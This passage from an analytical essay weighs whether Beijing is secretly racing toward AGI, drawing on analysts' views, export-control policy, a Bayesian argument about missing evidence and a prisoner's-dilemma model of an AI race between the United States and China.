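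China's strongest models come from competing companies. DeepSeek reportedly raised $15 billion in October 2026 from Tencent and the battery maker CATL. Liang has said that DeepSeek's goal is AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, spoke in 2025 of building superintelligence. As in the United States, executives talk about such goals more freely than officials do in government documents, and ambitious goals also help companies recruit and raise money.

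### Three readings of Beijing

Kyle Chan thinks Chinese policymakers want to spread a useful technology and are not aiming at AGI, and this explains most of what they have published and funded. Rendall and colleagues add that Beijing has not adopted the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They also quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

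*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines a country as racing if its decisions about advanced AI are driven mainly by the goal of reaching AGI before anyone else. Such a country should therefore avoid rules that slow its own developers, and try to slow its rivals. Several of Beijing's policies do not look like racing by this definition. The government requires companies to register public chatbots before launch, restricts their purchases of chips they want, and lets them publish models that American developers can study.

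Chinese leaders may instead have paid little attention to AGI until DeepSeek's success, and have been catching up since. That would fit the timing of the travel limits, the Politburo session, the Manus decision and the draft controls, which all came after January 2025. But DeepSeek's success also showed officials that China had something worth stealing, and that alone would have led them to tighten controls at the same time. In Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), Chinese experts said that the country used to import most of its technology and now exports it too, so it needs to protect more. The refusal of Nvidia's chips counts against the first explanation, since a government that had just become convinced that AGI was near would have bought more.

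Few specialists claim outright that Beijing is hiding a large AGI program. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET come closest, arguing that Chinese institutes are pursuing AGI through brain-inspired methods and robotics as well as language models, and that Americans who watch only the well-known companies will miss this work. But their evidence is largely papers and plans published by Chinese sources, so the work they describe is overlooked more than hidden.

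Different officials may also hold different beliefs. Mid-level bureaucrats, academics and company researchers have shaped much of China's AI regulation, while top leaders gave only general guidance. Ministries spent months consulting companies about the October draft and changed it in response, according to Yuyuan Tantian. The result may reflect what commerce officials and AI companies could agree on rather than what Xi expects from AI.

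### What missing evidence is worth

A lack of evidence counts much against a secret program only if outsiders would probably have noticed one. Suppose an analyst starts with a 20 percent chance that Beijing has a centralized AGI program. If foreigners would have a 60 percent chance of detecting such a program, finding nothing lowers the analyst's estimate to about 9 percent. If Chinese secrecy reduces the chance of detection to 10 percent, the estimate falls only to about 18 percent.

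A Chinese program that tried to match the leading American companies would be hard to hide, because it would need hundreds of thousands of chips, a great deal of electricity, and many researchers who would stop publishing. Flerov noticed in 1942 that the leading fission physicists had stopped publishing. Nobody has found a similar change in China, where DeepSeek and others still publish detailed papers along with their models. A small program would be far easier to hide. Kurchatov's laboratory had about 100 staff in 1944, and a Chinese team of that size could now start from the best open models without drawing attention.

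Secrecy also makes the available evidence harder to interpret. Chinese officials conceal many things that have no military value, so a missing budget line or a researcher who can't travel is weaker evidence than it would be in a more open country. An analyst should not treat both publishing models and withholding them as signs of a hidden program, because then no conduct could count against the theory that one exists.

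### How each side's reading changes the other

Chinese officials justify their restrictions partly by pointing to foreign ones. *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (JRJ, 2026) carries the commerce ministry's statement that all the major economies had imposed export controls on AI and the other listed technologies, and that China was following international practice. Yuyuan Tantian cited the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule and Amodei's proposal for a coalition of democracies to control AI's supply chain. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Lutnick's remark about getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American chips had insulted senior leaders and helped turn regulators against the H20.

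Americans can easily misread the Chinese response. Officials in Washington who believe China is racing may see blocked chips and confiscated passports as preparations for a contest, and tighten US controls. Beijing then has more reason to think Washington is trying to dominate it. Rendall and colleagues warn that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start if the story of a race becomes widely accepted.

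Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. In their illustration, each country gets a payoff of 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They object that racing is much more dangerous than this assumes, even for the winner. If those dangers reduce the payoff of any country that races by 1.5, a country that races alone gets 2.5, less than the 3 it would get if both held back. If both race, each gets 0.5, still better than the 0 it would get by holding back alone.

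With these numbers, a government should race only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to be racing. Two governments that both prefer to hold back could therefore start a race if each misjudges the other. China Money Network reports that Washington and Beijing agreed to begin discussions on AI after Xi visited the United States in 2026. Discussions may not correct such a mistake, because a government would deny racing even if it were doing so.
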